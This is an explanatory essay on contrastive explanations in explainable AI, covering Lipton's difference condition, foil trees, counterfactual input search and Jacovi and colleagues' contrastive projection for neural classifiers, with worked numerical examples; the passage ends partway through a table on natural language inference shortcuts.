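# Contrastive explanations of single model decisions, and why they fall short for sequences of decisions

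## Why this output rather than that one

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?". Philosophers of science developed the idea in the 1980s, partly to account for why people name only one or two of an event's causes. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people, later adopted it for questions such as why an image classifier labelled a picture a crow rather than a magpie. Miller (2018) points out in *Contrastive Explanation* that, before the field took its present form, users of the early medical expert system MYCIN could already ask "Why didn't you do X?"

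*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses a hiring decision to show that the best explanation depends on the alternative being considered, even when the decision and its causes stay the same. A complete answer to why a company hired Person X would list every cause, including that X applied, has a relevant degree and has professional experience. If the question is why the company hired X rather than not hiring X, the answer can leave out the application, because a company can only turn down someone who has applied. If the question is why it hired X rather than Person Y, the answer may also leave out the degree, since Y may have one too.

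The fact is the event that the questioner wants explained, and the foil is the alternative that the question names or implies. People often leave the foil unspoken, which leads to misunderstandings. Miller retells a story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that he did it because the money was there. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

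### Lipton's difference condition

In a 1990 paper also called *Contrastive Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton defended a causal view of explanation, on which understanding an event means knowing some of its causal history. Every event has too many causes to list, and Lipton's difference condition determines which to cite. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, meaning the events that led to Q not happening.

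Lipton's standard example concerns paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Smith developed paresis and Jones did not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it does not explain the contrast. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton likens this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for the cause among the differences.

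The condition shortens explanations. A classifier's explainer might justify the label "crow" by pointing to the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour in the picture. Someone who asks "why a crow rather than a magpie?" already accepts that the picture shows a bird, and a magpie also has a beak, feathers, wings and feet. In Miller's version of this example, a good answer mentions only what differs, such as the magpie's white colouring. The explainer can thus infer from the foil what the questioner takes for granted, and can give a good answer without knowing all the causes.

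Lipton's objections to rival accounts help show what a contrast involves. Dennis Temple held that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", which one can naturally answer by explaining P and noting that P rules Q out. Lipton's counterexample is a high-altitude race won by Johnson, who does unusually well at altitude. Johnson's skill at altitude explains why Johnson beat Christie, who lacks it, but not why Johnson beat Williams, who is also an altitude specialist. If it were enough to explain Johnson's victory and note that only one runner can win, an explanation that worked for Christie would also work for Williams.

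David Lewis proposed a view closer to Lipton's, in which an explanation cites a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and an invitation to Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, but it would no longer explain his choice. Lipton's condition correctly excludes it, because the history of his not going to Oxford would then contain a corresponding event, the Oxford invitation.

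Lipton thought the account was incomplete. It needs a principle for deciding which events "correspond" and a way to handle several differences at once, especially when they have opposing effects. It also works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer in which the mercury fell. Most questions about a model's output are like this, with one input, one output, and an alternative that the questioner only imagines.

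### Imagined alternatives and actual cases

Miller's paper tries to make the idea precise enough for AI, and it treats questions like the thermometer one separately from questions like the Smith-and-Jones one. It uses structural causal models, in which equations determine the value of each variable from the values of others, and a context *u* sets the values that come from outside the model. A model *M* together with a context is called a situation.

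Miller calls a question counterfactual when its alternative is imagined. Such a question is about one situation and has the form "why φ rather than ψ in (*M*, *u*)?", where φ is the fact and ψ is a foil that could not have been true alongside it. Miller calls a question bi-factual when it is about two situations and both outcomes occurred. It has the form "why φ in (*M*, *u*) but ψ in (*M*′, *u*′)?" For example, a user of a diagnostic system might ask why it diagnosed one disease rather than another for this patient, which is a counterfactual question. The user might also ask why it gave this diagnosis today and a different one for a similar patient last week, which is a bi-factual question. The two models may also differ, as when someone asks why an updated system has changed its answer.

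More recent work in formal logic allows both kinds of contrast. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) covers the contrast between the fact that Alice got a job and the false statement that Bob got it, where the explainer has to look for differences between two actual people. It also covers the question of why the system classes Bob as a theorist rather than as an AI expert, which concerns only one person.

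For the imagined alternative, Miller defines the answer as a pair of settings of the same variables. The actual setting must be part of a cause of the fact. The other setting must be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The two settings may have nothing in common, and together they must cover every such difference. Miller's worked case is a toy classifier of arthropods:

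| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Two pairs qualify for explaining why the classifier output "bee" rather than "fly": (stinger, no stinger) and (four wings, two wings). The six legs are also a cause of the output, since the classifier would not have output "bee" for any other number, but they fail the difference condition because flies have six legs too. An explanation then includes only the differences the questioner does not already know. These are causes of the classifier's output, not of the insect being a bee, so having four wings leads this classifier to output "bee" but does not make an insect one.

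The definition requires that the model allow the foil. If no possible situation produces the foil, there is no difference to cite, and Miller suggests that the right reply is that the foil is infeasible. This requirement rarely matters for a classifier, but it matters a good deal once earlier choices restrict what can happen later.

*Why this and not that?* (2025) gives a similar structure without causal models. Its answer consists of three formulas, each as short as possible. The first states what holds in the actual case, the second what would have to hold instead, and the third the background the two cases share. The first and third together entail the fact and exclude the foil, while the second and third entail the foil and exclude the fact.

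### Contrasts, changed inputs and local explanations

A contrastive explanation is easily confused with what the explainable AI literature calls a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that yields another output. For example, if the applicant had earned a little more, the model would have approved the loan. A contrastive explanation states what separates two given outputs. A changed input may be good evidence of that difference, but someone still has to work out the difference from it, and Miller complains that most papers on "why not?" questions skip this step.

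Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, add that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outputs. This makes sense, because any change of output then lands on the foil. With ten possible outputs, a small change to the input may well lead to an alternative nobody asked about. (Their experiment, with 628 participants, also bears on whether contrasts help people learn.)

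Papers use the terms "contrastive explanation" and "counterfactual" inconsistently. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) warns that they are not synonyms, while *ReasonX* (2026) uses "contrastive explanation" for what others call a counterfactual, an instance similar to the one in question but with a different predicted outcome. In the narrower sense, a contrastive explanation states the difference between fact and foil, and this is the sense that connects with Lipton's condition.

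Explanations can also be local, accounting for the output on one input, or global, describing the model's behaviour over many inputs. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example of each: LIME fits a simple model around one input, while a partial dependence plot summarises a feature's overall effect. The two best-developed contrastive methods for classifiers are both local. Foil trees, from *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018), use a small decision tree trained around the input, and the method of Jacovi and colleagues isolates the part of a network's internal representation that separates fact from foil.

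### From one output to a sequence of actions

Foil trees and the method of Jacovi and colleagues explain single-step models, which map one input to one output, *y* = *f*(*x*). The output does not affect later inputs. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that a network can go through many internal steps and still count as single-step, provided it is judged on a single prediction. A language model is single-step when it sorts one email, but not when it books a flight by searching, comparing and paying, because each action changes the inputs it receives next.

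The terms for sequences of decisions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. A car choosing its route can illustrate them. The definitions follow Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and, for the action value, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026).

- A state, *s*, is the description of the situation in which the agent acts at one step: the car's position, say, and the traffic around it.
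- An action, *a*, is what the agent does there, such as turning onto road A.
- The transition, *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), gives the probability of each next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*.
- The reward, *R*(*s*, *a*), is a number that scores the action in that state, perhaps minus one for each minute of driving.
- The policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of actions, in each state.
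- A trajectory, τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …), is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task.
- The action value or Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …], is the expected total reward of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a given policy.

In the last line, *r*₀ is the reward for the action itself, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

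The state is often more than what the agent can currently see. Murphy describes a maze in which the same view of a door could come from several places, each requiring a different action. To act well, the agent has to remember how it got there, so its past becomes part of the input. Chaduvula and colleagues include memory, retrieved documents, available tools and past observations among the things that a choice depends on for an agent built on a language model.

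*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains why a vehicle took road A instead of another route, road B, by supposing that it had taken B, which would have made the trip longer. The difference that justifies road A may lie further along the route, even if everything visible at the junction favours road B. Suppose road A begins with a slow stretch of 10 minutes and then needs another 10 to reach the destination, while road B begins with a quick stretch of 4 minutes and then needs another 26. The immediate rewards, −10 for A and −4 for B, favour B. With no discounting, the action values, −20 for A and −30 for B, favour A.

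The figure of −30 also depends on what the car would do after turning onto B. If a shortcut leads off road B and the car's policy is to take it, the value of B might be −18, and choosing A would then look like a mistake. So the foil is now an alternative action together with some assumption about the behaviour that follows it, rather than a single alternative output.

A policy maps states to actions, so one can explain a single action by holding the state fixed, treating the action as a class label, and asking which features of the state tipped the choice from B to A. There will usually be a correct answer, for instance that the car's map data marked a queue at the bridge on road B, but it may not be what the questioner wanted to know. Chaduvula and colleagues phrase the question for agents as why this action *now*, given the alternatives open in the current state, and they argue that explaining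 a whole run requires a way to combine the feature scores for individual steps. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing the causes of agents' behaviour, reports that the causal evidence often lies far from the behaviour it explains. The difference between fact and foil may therefore lie many steps before the action, or many steps after it. This leaves open whether "this feature made the difference" still answers "why this rather than that?" when the output is one move among many.

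## Foil trees: contrasting two classes with decision rules

For a classifier, naming the features that made the difference answers "why this rather than that?", so the problem is how to find them. In 2018 most methods scored each input feature by its contribution to the output, then showed the whole ranked list or cut it off at an arbitrary point. Van der Waa and colleagues wanted to use the foil to choose which features to show. They point out that comparing separate feature rankings for the fact and the foil can miss differences, because a feature can have the same rank in both and still work in entirely different ways. For example, petal width might be the most important feature for recognising two species of iris, one because its petals are narrow and the other because they are wide. Rules avoid this problem because they specify which values count towards which class.

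The rules come from a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features. Each branch ends in a leaf that assigns a class. The tree is a surrogate model, which imitates a complex model using rules simple enough for people to read. Building it requires only the complex model's outputs, so the method works with any classifier.

### The eight steps

1. Retrieve the fact, which is the class the model gave to the input.
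2. Identify the foil. The user may name it. Otherwise the method takes the model's second most likely class, which may not be the one the user had in mind.
3. Collect a local data set, either by sampling existing data or by generating new points, and have the model label every point.
4. Train a decision tree on these points to separate the foil from all other classes. Points similar to the input get more weight, as they do in LIME.
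5. Find the fact-leaf, which is the leaf the input falls into.
6. Find a foil-leaf. Of the leaves that assign the foil, take the one with the fewest tests between it and the fact-leaf.
7. Compare the two paths from the top of the tree. Remove the conditions they share, and merge any remaining conditions that concern the same feature.
8. Put what remains into words.

An invented example shows the steps at work. A lender's model approves applications, refuses them or refers them to a clerk. It refuses an applicant with an income of £28,000 and debts of £12,000, who asks why it refused the loan rather than approving it. The foil is "approve", so the tree learns to separate approvals from everything else. Suppose it has these five leaves, with amounts in thousands of pounds:

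| Conditions from the top of the tree | Tree's output | Samples the model approved |
|---|---|---|
| income ≤ 20 | not approve | 0 of 40 |
| income > 20, debt > 10, income ≤ 40 | not approve | 2 of 50 |
| income > 20, debt > 10, income > 40 | approve | 5 of 8 |
| income > 20, debt ≤ 10, debt ≤ 6 | approve | 57 of 60 |
| income > 20, debt ≤ 10, debt > 6 | not approve | 6 of 30 |

The applicant falls into the second leaf. Only one test, whether income exceeds 40, separates this leaf from the high-income leaf below it in the table, while three tests separate it from the low-debt leaf, so the method picks the high-income leaf. The applicant's path and the path to the high-income leaf both include "income > 20" and "debt > 10", so the explanation omits them. It gives only the remaining difference, that the applicant would need an income above £40,000 to be approved.

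This is the shortest answer but perhaps not the best one, because the model approved only five of the eight samples in that leaf. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest treating the tree as a graph and looking for the path from the fact-leaf to a foil-leaf with the lowest total weight. If every edge has weight 1, the path to the high-income leaf has a total of 2, and the path to the low-debt leaf has a total of 4. They propose giving lower weights to edges that lead to accurate leaves but do not specify the exact weights. Suppose the last edge into a foil-leaf has a weight of 1 plus ten times the leaf's error rate. The total is then 1 + 4.75 = 5.75 for the high-income leaf and 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 for the low-debt leaf. The answer changes to "debt would have to be at most £6,000", after "debt ≤ 10" and "debt ≤ 6" are merged into one condition. The same tree can therefore produce two different pieces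 of advice, depending on a weighting that the applicant never sees.

### Why the reverse question gets a different answer

The tree separates the foil from all other classes together, so reversing the question from "why A, not B?" to "why B, not A?" requires a new tree with A as the foil. Suppose the model approves a second applicant, who has the same income as the first and £5,000 of debt, and someone asks why it approved this loan rather than refusing it. The new tree separates refusals from approvals and referrals, and its rule for refusals might be "debt above £10,000". Reversing the first applicant's answer would have given "debt above £6,000", which is wrong because the model mostly refers people with debts between £6,000 and £10,000 to a clerk.

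The fact has little influence on the answer because it is grouped with all the other classes that are "not the foil". Some conditions in the answer may therefore separate the foil from a class nobody mentioned. This cannot happen with only two classes, since "not the foil" is then the fact. The two answers still differ in direction, because each describes the other side of the boundary.

### What the 2018 tests found

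Van der Waa and colleagues tried the method on three standard data sets, covering iris flowers, diabetes among Pima women, and heart disease among Cleveland patients. On each, they trained a random forest, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. They always used the second most likely class as the foil. They scored the trees with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Accuracy here is the tree's F1 against the true labels, and fidelity is its F1 against the model's outputs. The ranges below are across the four models.

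| Data set | Model's F1 | Mean length (features) | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.93–0.97 | 1.32–1.94 (4) | 0.87–0.96 | 0.87–0.97 |
| Pima diabetes | 1.00 | 0.98–1.66 (9) | 0.94–0.99 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Heart disease | 0.94–1.00 | 1.19–1.56 (13) | 0.86–0.99 | 0.86–0.99 |

Over all twelve combinations, the mean length was 1.33 rules, the mean fidelity 0.93 and the mean accuracy 0.92. Each explanation took at most about a tenth of a second to produce. One or two conditions are far fewer than the 13 features of the heart data, but the reduction is smaller for the iris data, which has only four features.

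For three of the four models on the diabetes data, explanations had a mean length of 0.98 conditions. An explanation needs at least one condition, so a mean below 1 implies that some cases got no explanation. The share was about 2 in 100, or higher if some explanations had two or more conditions. Van der Waa and colleagues confirm that they found rules of length zero but do not give the cause. The tree may have misclassified the input as the foil, which would leave no path between the two leaves. Including these zero-length rules also lowers the mean, which makes the explanations look more concise than they are.

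The models' F1 of 1.00 on the diabetes data is hard to believe. The review table in *An XGBoost-based predictive framework for diabetes mellitus multi-classification* lists accuracies from 69% to 97% for two-class prediction on these data, and *Advanced supervised machine learning methods for precise diabetes mellitus prediction* reports an F1 of 94% for its best model. A perfect score is especially suspicious for logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary between the sick and the healthy. The trees' accuracy and fidelity are equal in every diabetes row, as they should be if the models' outputs matched the labels, so the 1.00 does not look like a misprint.

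The inputs may have mistakenly included the diagnosis. Van der Waa and colleagues count nine features, but mlbench's *PimaIndiansDiabetes*, a copy of the data for the statistical language R, has eight measurements and a ninth variable that is the diagnosis. A tree with access to the diagnosis would need only one test, which would fit the lengths near 1. This is a guess, since they may have counted all the columns when describing the data, and three of the four heart disease models also score 1.00 even though their feature count doesn't suggest the same mistake.

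Leaving out the seven combinations with a perfect score changes the averages only a little, to a length of 1.49, a fidelity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.90. But four of the five remaining combinations use the iris data, which are easy to classify. So the tests show that the method can produce short rules that mostly agree with the model, but they provide little evidence about how it does on harder problems.

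### The iris dialogue, corrected

Van der Waa and colleagues illustrate the method with a short dialogue. The system labels a flower Setosa, and the user asks why Setosa and not Versicolor. The system replies that for Versicolor the petal width should be smaller and the sepal width larger. When the user asks for numbers, it gives a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm.

This is the wrong way round, apparently with the fact and the foil swapped. In the iris data, Setosa petals are 0.1 to 0.6 cm wide and Versicolor petals are 1.0 to 1.8 cm wide, so a petal width of at most 0.8 cm indicates Setosa. Wide sepals are also more typical of Setosa.

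In the corrected dialogue, the system labels a flower Versicolor and the user asks why it is Versicolor and not Setosa. The system replies that for the flower to be Setosa, its petals should be narrower (at most 0.8 cm) and its sepals wider (above 3.3 cm). The original question was about a Setosa flower, so the correct answer to it is that the petals would have to be wider.

*Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)* (Robeer, 2018), the documentation for the method's software, gives an example with the species in the correct order. A random forest predicted Setosa instead of Versicolor because the sepal length was at most 6.517 cm and the petal width at most 0.868 cm. The petal condition makes sense, but the sepal condition is odd because most Versicolor flowers also have sepals shorter than 6.5 cm. The sepal condition helped define the foil-leaf the method chose,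 but it does not separate the two species in general.

### What followed

The 2018 paper was a preliminary study that left user tests and better ways of choosing the foil-leaf for later. Robeer, who co-wrote it, took both further. The software can choose the closest foil-leaf, the one with the most samples of the foil, the most informative one or a random one. It also handles numerical predictions, with "higher" or "lower" as the foil. Robeer's master's thesis, *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning* (2018), reports a fidelity of 94%, an accuracy of 88% and a mean length of 1.19, against 5.37 for explanations without a foil. It also includes an experiment with 121 participants.

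Later work adapted the method to particular needs. Veugen, Kamphorst and Marcus (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, compute foil trees with cryptographic techniques that keep both the training data and the model private. *Tribe or Not?* (2023) describes a tool for examining differences between groups, which uses the fact-leaf and the nearest foil-leaf to explain why a classifier assigned a tweet to one group rather than another. The tool also shows a similar, real tweet from the foil-leaf that the classifier classified correctly. The explanation can then compare two actual cases instead of relying on an imagined alternative, and Lipton's difference condition works best when both cases are actual.

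Other researchers had a similar idea at the same time. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) also fits a decision tree around the input. It gives the path to the input's leaf as the reason for the output, and looks for alternatives among all the paths that lead to a different class, so no one has to name a foil.

### Searching for a changed input

A more common approach does without the tree and searches directly for a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, express this as an optimisation problem. Given an input *x* and a desired output *y*′, they look for the changed input *x*′ that solves

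arg min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises distance from the original input. In practice, they raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y*′. The model stays fixed while the input changes, the reverse of training. On the Pima data, for example, they found that one woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her serum insulin had been 154.3.

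The answer depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the network predicted above-average results. The researchers searched for the smallest change that would have led to an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search lowered the grade average to −1.6, which is impossible. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even this change counted as small. They then divided each change by the typical spread of that feature and added up the absolute values, which also tends to leave most features unchanged. The new answer kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

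The formula of Wachter and colleagues contains a target, so a user can name the foil. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, look for the smallest change that leads to any other class. They are interested in "pertinent negatives", features whose absence matters to the classification. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. For a neural network, they search for the smallest addition δ to the input *x*₀ that changes the class. The part of their objective that drives the change is

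max{ Pred(*x*₀ + δ)[*t*₀] − max over *i* ≠ *t*₀ of Pred(*x*₀ + δ)[*i*], −κ },

where Pred gives the score of each class, *t*₀ is the original class and κ sets how clearly another class must win. Further terms keep the addition small and the result realistic. Because the inner maximum covers every other class, the easiest one to reach becomes the foil. For a handwritten 3, the method found that a short horizontal line at the top would have turned it into a 5. This does not help someone who asked why the digit was a 3 rather than an 8. Replacing the inner maximum with the score for 8 would fix that, so the missing foil is a choice of objective and not a limit of this kind of search.

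A changed input is also a single point, while a foil tree gives a range. The rule "petal width at most 0.8 cm" shows where the boundary lies, but a user given only "petal width 0.7 cm" can't tell whether 0.75 cm would also have worked.

By 2026 such searches had to meet more requirements. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) requires a changed input to reach a named target class, stay close to the original, look like real data and change as few features as possible. The system changes one feature at a time and learns to produce many alternatives, producing better ones more often. It can also rule out changes to fixed features, such as age, without retraining.

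These aims conflict. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 data sets under the same conditions, and no method was best on every measure. Some methods that found the closest changed inputs produced unrealistic ones, and the methods that changed the fewest features did not stay closest to the data. Running times ranged from under a second to nearly eight minutes. For data sets with several classes, the benchmark only tested changes between one chosen pair, so it provides little evidence about how the choice of foil affects the results.

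The foil gets even less attention in theoretical work. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) define success as reaching any class other than the original. They identify five possible families of methods and show that nearly all existing methods belong to just one, which offers new feature values that would change the class of the particular input. They also prove that no method that uses only new values can always give an answer and also guarantee that every input with those values gets a different class. The loan example shows why such a guarantee is unrealistic. "Debt at most £6,000" would get the first applicant approved by the tree, but not someone with an income of £15,000. The answer relies on "income > 20", which the method removed because the fact-leaf and the foil-leaf share it.

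### Is the rule true of the model?

The main objection to foil trees is that their rules describe the surrogate rather than the lender's model. An applicant who follows the tree's advice and reduces their debts to £6,000 will still be refused a loan if the model only approves people with debts of at most £4,000. A direct search avoids this problem because it tests each candidate on the model itself.

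Wachter and colleagues make a related argument against local surrogates that use straight lines. They fit lines to a one-variable curve over ranges of different widths around the same point. The line rises or falls depending on the width, so the explanations contradict each other. They then ask which value of the variable would give a score of −10. One line gives −2.5, but the true score there is 91.5. A direct search finds the correct value, 2.15. A tree can follow a curve better than a straight line can, but someone still has to decide how large an area it should cover.

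Van der Waa and colleagues reply that the tree only has to be right near the input, which is why they give nearby points more weight, and that its measured fidelity is high. This is reasonable, but they calculated fidelity over the whole test set, including points far from the input, so it does not quite test whether the tree is right nearby. A tree could score well on the whole set and still put the boundary in the wrong place for this applicant, or score badly and still be accurate near the applicant.

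Even high fidelity near the input does not guarantee a contrast. *ReasonX* tests small local trees on five income and credit data sets and reports fidelity between 0.87 and 0.99. The trees produced a contrastive rule for every case on two of the data sets, but for only 65% of cases on South German Credit, despite a fidelity of 0.95. *ReasonX* attributes this to samples that sometimes covered too small an area to cross the model's boundary. If the model gives almost every nearby sample the same class, a tree can agree with it almost perfectly and still contain no foil-leaf. Sampling a wider area would include the foil but could make the tree less accurate.

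A better check is to change the input as the rule suggests and run the model on the result. *ReasonX* can do this for its rules and examples to estimate how likely they are to lie on the other side of the model's boundary. The check takes very little computation, and it lets us treat the tree's rules as suggestions to test on the model. The 2018 paper on foil trees does not report such a test, so we cannot tell from its fidelity of 0.93 how often following a rule would have produced the foil.

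A good reason to accept a surrogate tree is that the closest changed input is easier to compute for a decision tree than for many other models. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that efficient algorithms exist for decision trees, but that the problem is NP-hard for neural networks and for combinations of many trees, which means that an efficient algorithm that always works probably does not exist. The paper also proves that, for yes-or-no inputs and under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer even within an exponentially large factor of the best one. These are worst-case results, and the paper notes that imperfect searches often find useful explanations. Still, a direct search of the original model may find a change that does alter its decision but is far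 from the closest one. A foil tree gives the closest change for the surrogate, which may not match the original model.

Both approaches work best when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as income or petal width. A tree over the pixels of a photograph would give rules about the brightness of single pixels, which nobody could use. Direct search also has trouble with images because, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, changes too small for a person to see can change the class. For images and text, an explanation has to express the difference between fact and foil in something other than raw inputs.

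## Contrasting two outputs inside a neural network

A neural network that classifies text turns the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then scores each class from that vector. Jacovi and colleagues look for the difference between fact and foil in the vector, where it may be easier to find than in the words.

Their method relies on the simple form of the last step. We call the vector *h*. For each class *i*, the last layer stores a weight vector *w*ᵢ of the same length, and the class's score is the dot product *w*ᵢ·*h*, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

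The fact beats the foil when *w*_fact·*h* is greater than *w*_foil·*h*, or equivalently when (*w*_fact − *w*_foil)·*h* is greater than zero. Jacovi and colleagues call the difference *u* = *w*_fact − *w*_foil the contrastive direction. Only the part of *h* that lies along *u* affects which of the two classes scores higher, so they keep that part and discard the rest by projecting *h* onto *u*:

*P*ᵤ*h* = (*u*·*h* / *u*·*u*) *u*.

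Take *h* = (3, 1, 2) and the weights in this table, which includes a third class:

| Class | Weights | Score from *h* | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | (2, 0, 1) | 8 | 2 |
| Foil | (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 0 |
| Third class | (2, −1, 0) | 5 | 3 |

Here *u* = (1, −1, 0), and both *u*·*h* and *u*·*u* equal 2, so the projected vector is (1, −1, 0). The fact and the foil both lose 6 points, so the gap between them stays at 2. Projection always preserves this gap, because the discarded part of *h* is at right angles to *u* and adds the same amount to both scores. Discarding it can change the scores themselves, contrary to a footnote in the paper. In this example the third class moves from last to first, so the projected vector is useful for comparing the fact with the foil but not for predicting the class.

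### Measuring what a factor contributes

The projection does not yet say which features of the text made the difference. To find out, Jacovi and colleagues remove a factor, such as a word or a concept, and see how the balance between fact and foil shifts. If *p* stands for the probabilities before the removal and *q* for those after it, their measure is

δ = *p*_fact / (*p*_fact + *p*_foil) − *q*_fact / (*q*_fact + *q*_foil).

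Each fraction is the fact's share of the probability that the two classes have between them. A positive δ means that the factor supported the fact against the foil. In the example, suppose that the first entry of *h* carries one concept and the third entry carries another, and that we remove a concept by setting its entry to zero:

| Removed | Scores (fact, foil, third) | Fact's probability | Fact's share against the foil | δ |
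|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8, 6, 5 | 0.84 | 0.88 | |
| First entry | 2, 3, −1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Third entry | 6, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0 |

The concept in the third entry helps make the fact probable, but it adds 2 points to the foil as well, so it does not explain the contrast. Similarly, Smith's syphilis in Lipton's example does not explain the contrast with Jones if Jones has syphilis too.

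The projection plays no part in these figures. The softmax's denominator cancels out of each share, which leaves

*p*_fact / (*p*_fact + *p*_foil) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*·*h*)).

The share therefore depends only on *u*·*h*, and projecting *h* does not change that number:

*u*·*P*ᵤ*h* = (*u*·*h* / *u*·*u*)(*u*·*u*) = *u*·*h*.

The same holds for the vector after the removal, so δ is the same with or without the projection. The contrast in the paper's δ results comes entirely from comparing two classes and ignoring the others, although the paper presents the projection as the step that makes an explanation contrastive and applies it before measuring δ. If a factor consists of words, anyone who can see the model's probabilities could calculate δ without looking inside the network.

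In this formula, the two classes' shares add up to 1, so for a given input, reversing the question by swapping fact and foil only changes the sign of δ. A factor that favours A over B therefore counts equally against B in the reversed question. With foil trees, the reversed question needs a new tree and can get a different answer.

The projection does change the probability of every class outside the pair, and with it the fact's overall probability. In the example, the fact falls from 0.84 to 0.26 while the third class rises from 0.04 to 0.71. Jacovi and colleagues measure such changes with a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), where *q* now stands for the probabilities after the projection. The divergence is zero if the projection changes nothing, and about 2.65 in the example.

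They applied it to a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. For biographies that the model labelled "attorney", the divergence was 2.195 when they kept only the direction separating attorneys from paralegals, and 0.528 when they kept only the one separating attorneys from DJs. The attorney-paralegal distinction therefore covers less of what the model needs to reach its answer, probably because the features that distinguish attorneys from DJs also distinguish them from people in many other jobs.

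### Removing words and erasing concepts

Jacovi and colleagues remove words by replacing each one with a mask, a placeholder for a missing word. Their model, RoBERTa-large, had learned language by filling in such placeholders, so masked text resembles its training data. If it didn't, the output might change merely because the input was unusual.

A concept such as a person's gender is harder to remove because many different words can express it. For concepts they use amnesic probing, a technique from earlier work that erases information from *h* itself:

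1. Label a set of examples according to whether the concept is present.
2. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept from *h*.
3. Remove from *h* the direction *c* that this classifier relies on, which gives *h*′ = *h* − (*c*·*h* / *c*·*c*) *c*.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier can detect the concept.

Step 3 does the opposite of projecting onto *u*, since it removes one direction and keeps everything else. In the example, setting the first entry of *h* to zero erased the direction *c* = (1, 0, 0).

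They planted clues in the training data to check whether the measure finds the right factor. In one version, every example of one class began with "Indeed," and every other example with "Though,". That first word should rank as the most important when the marked class is the fact or the foil, but not when the fact and foil are the other two classes. The method behaved as expected in 96% to 98% of 1,000 test cases, depending on which class they had marked. This is a good sign, but a planted clue that gives away the class is much easier to find than most of what a model uses.

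### Shortcuts and the alternatives they work against

Jacovi and colleagues began with natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Researchers already knew that models take shortcuts in this task. They tend to answer "entailment" when all the main words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, and "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a negation. Jacovi and colleagues tested which of the other two answers each shortcut counts against.

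| Factor | Fact | Foil | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | entailment | neutral | 0.433 |
| Word overlap | entailment | contradiction | 0.006 |
| Negation | contradiction | entailment | 0.195 |
| Negation | contradiction | neutral | 0.051 |

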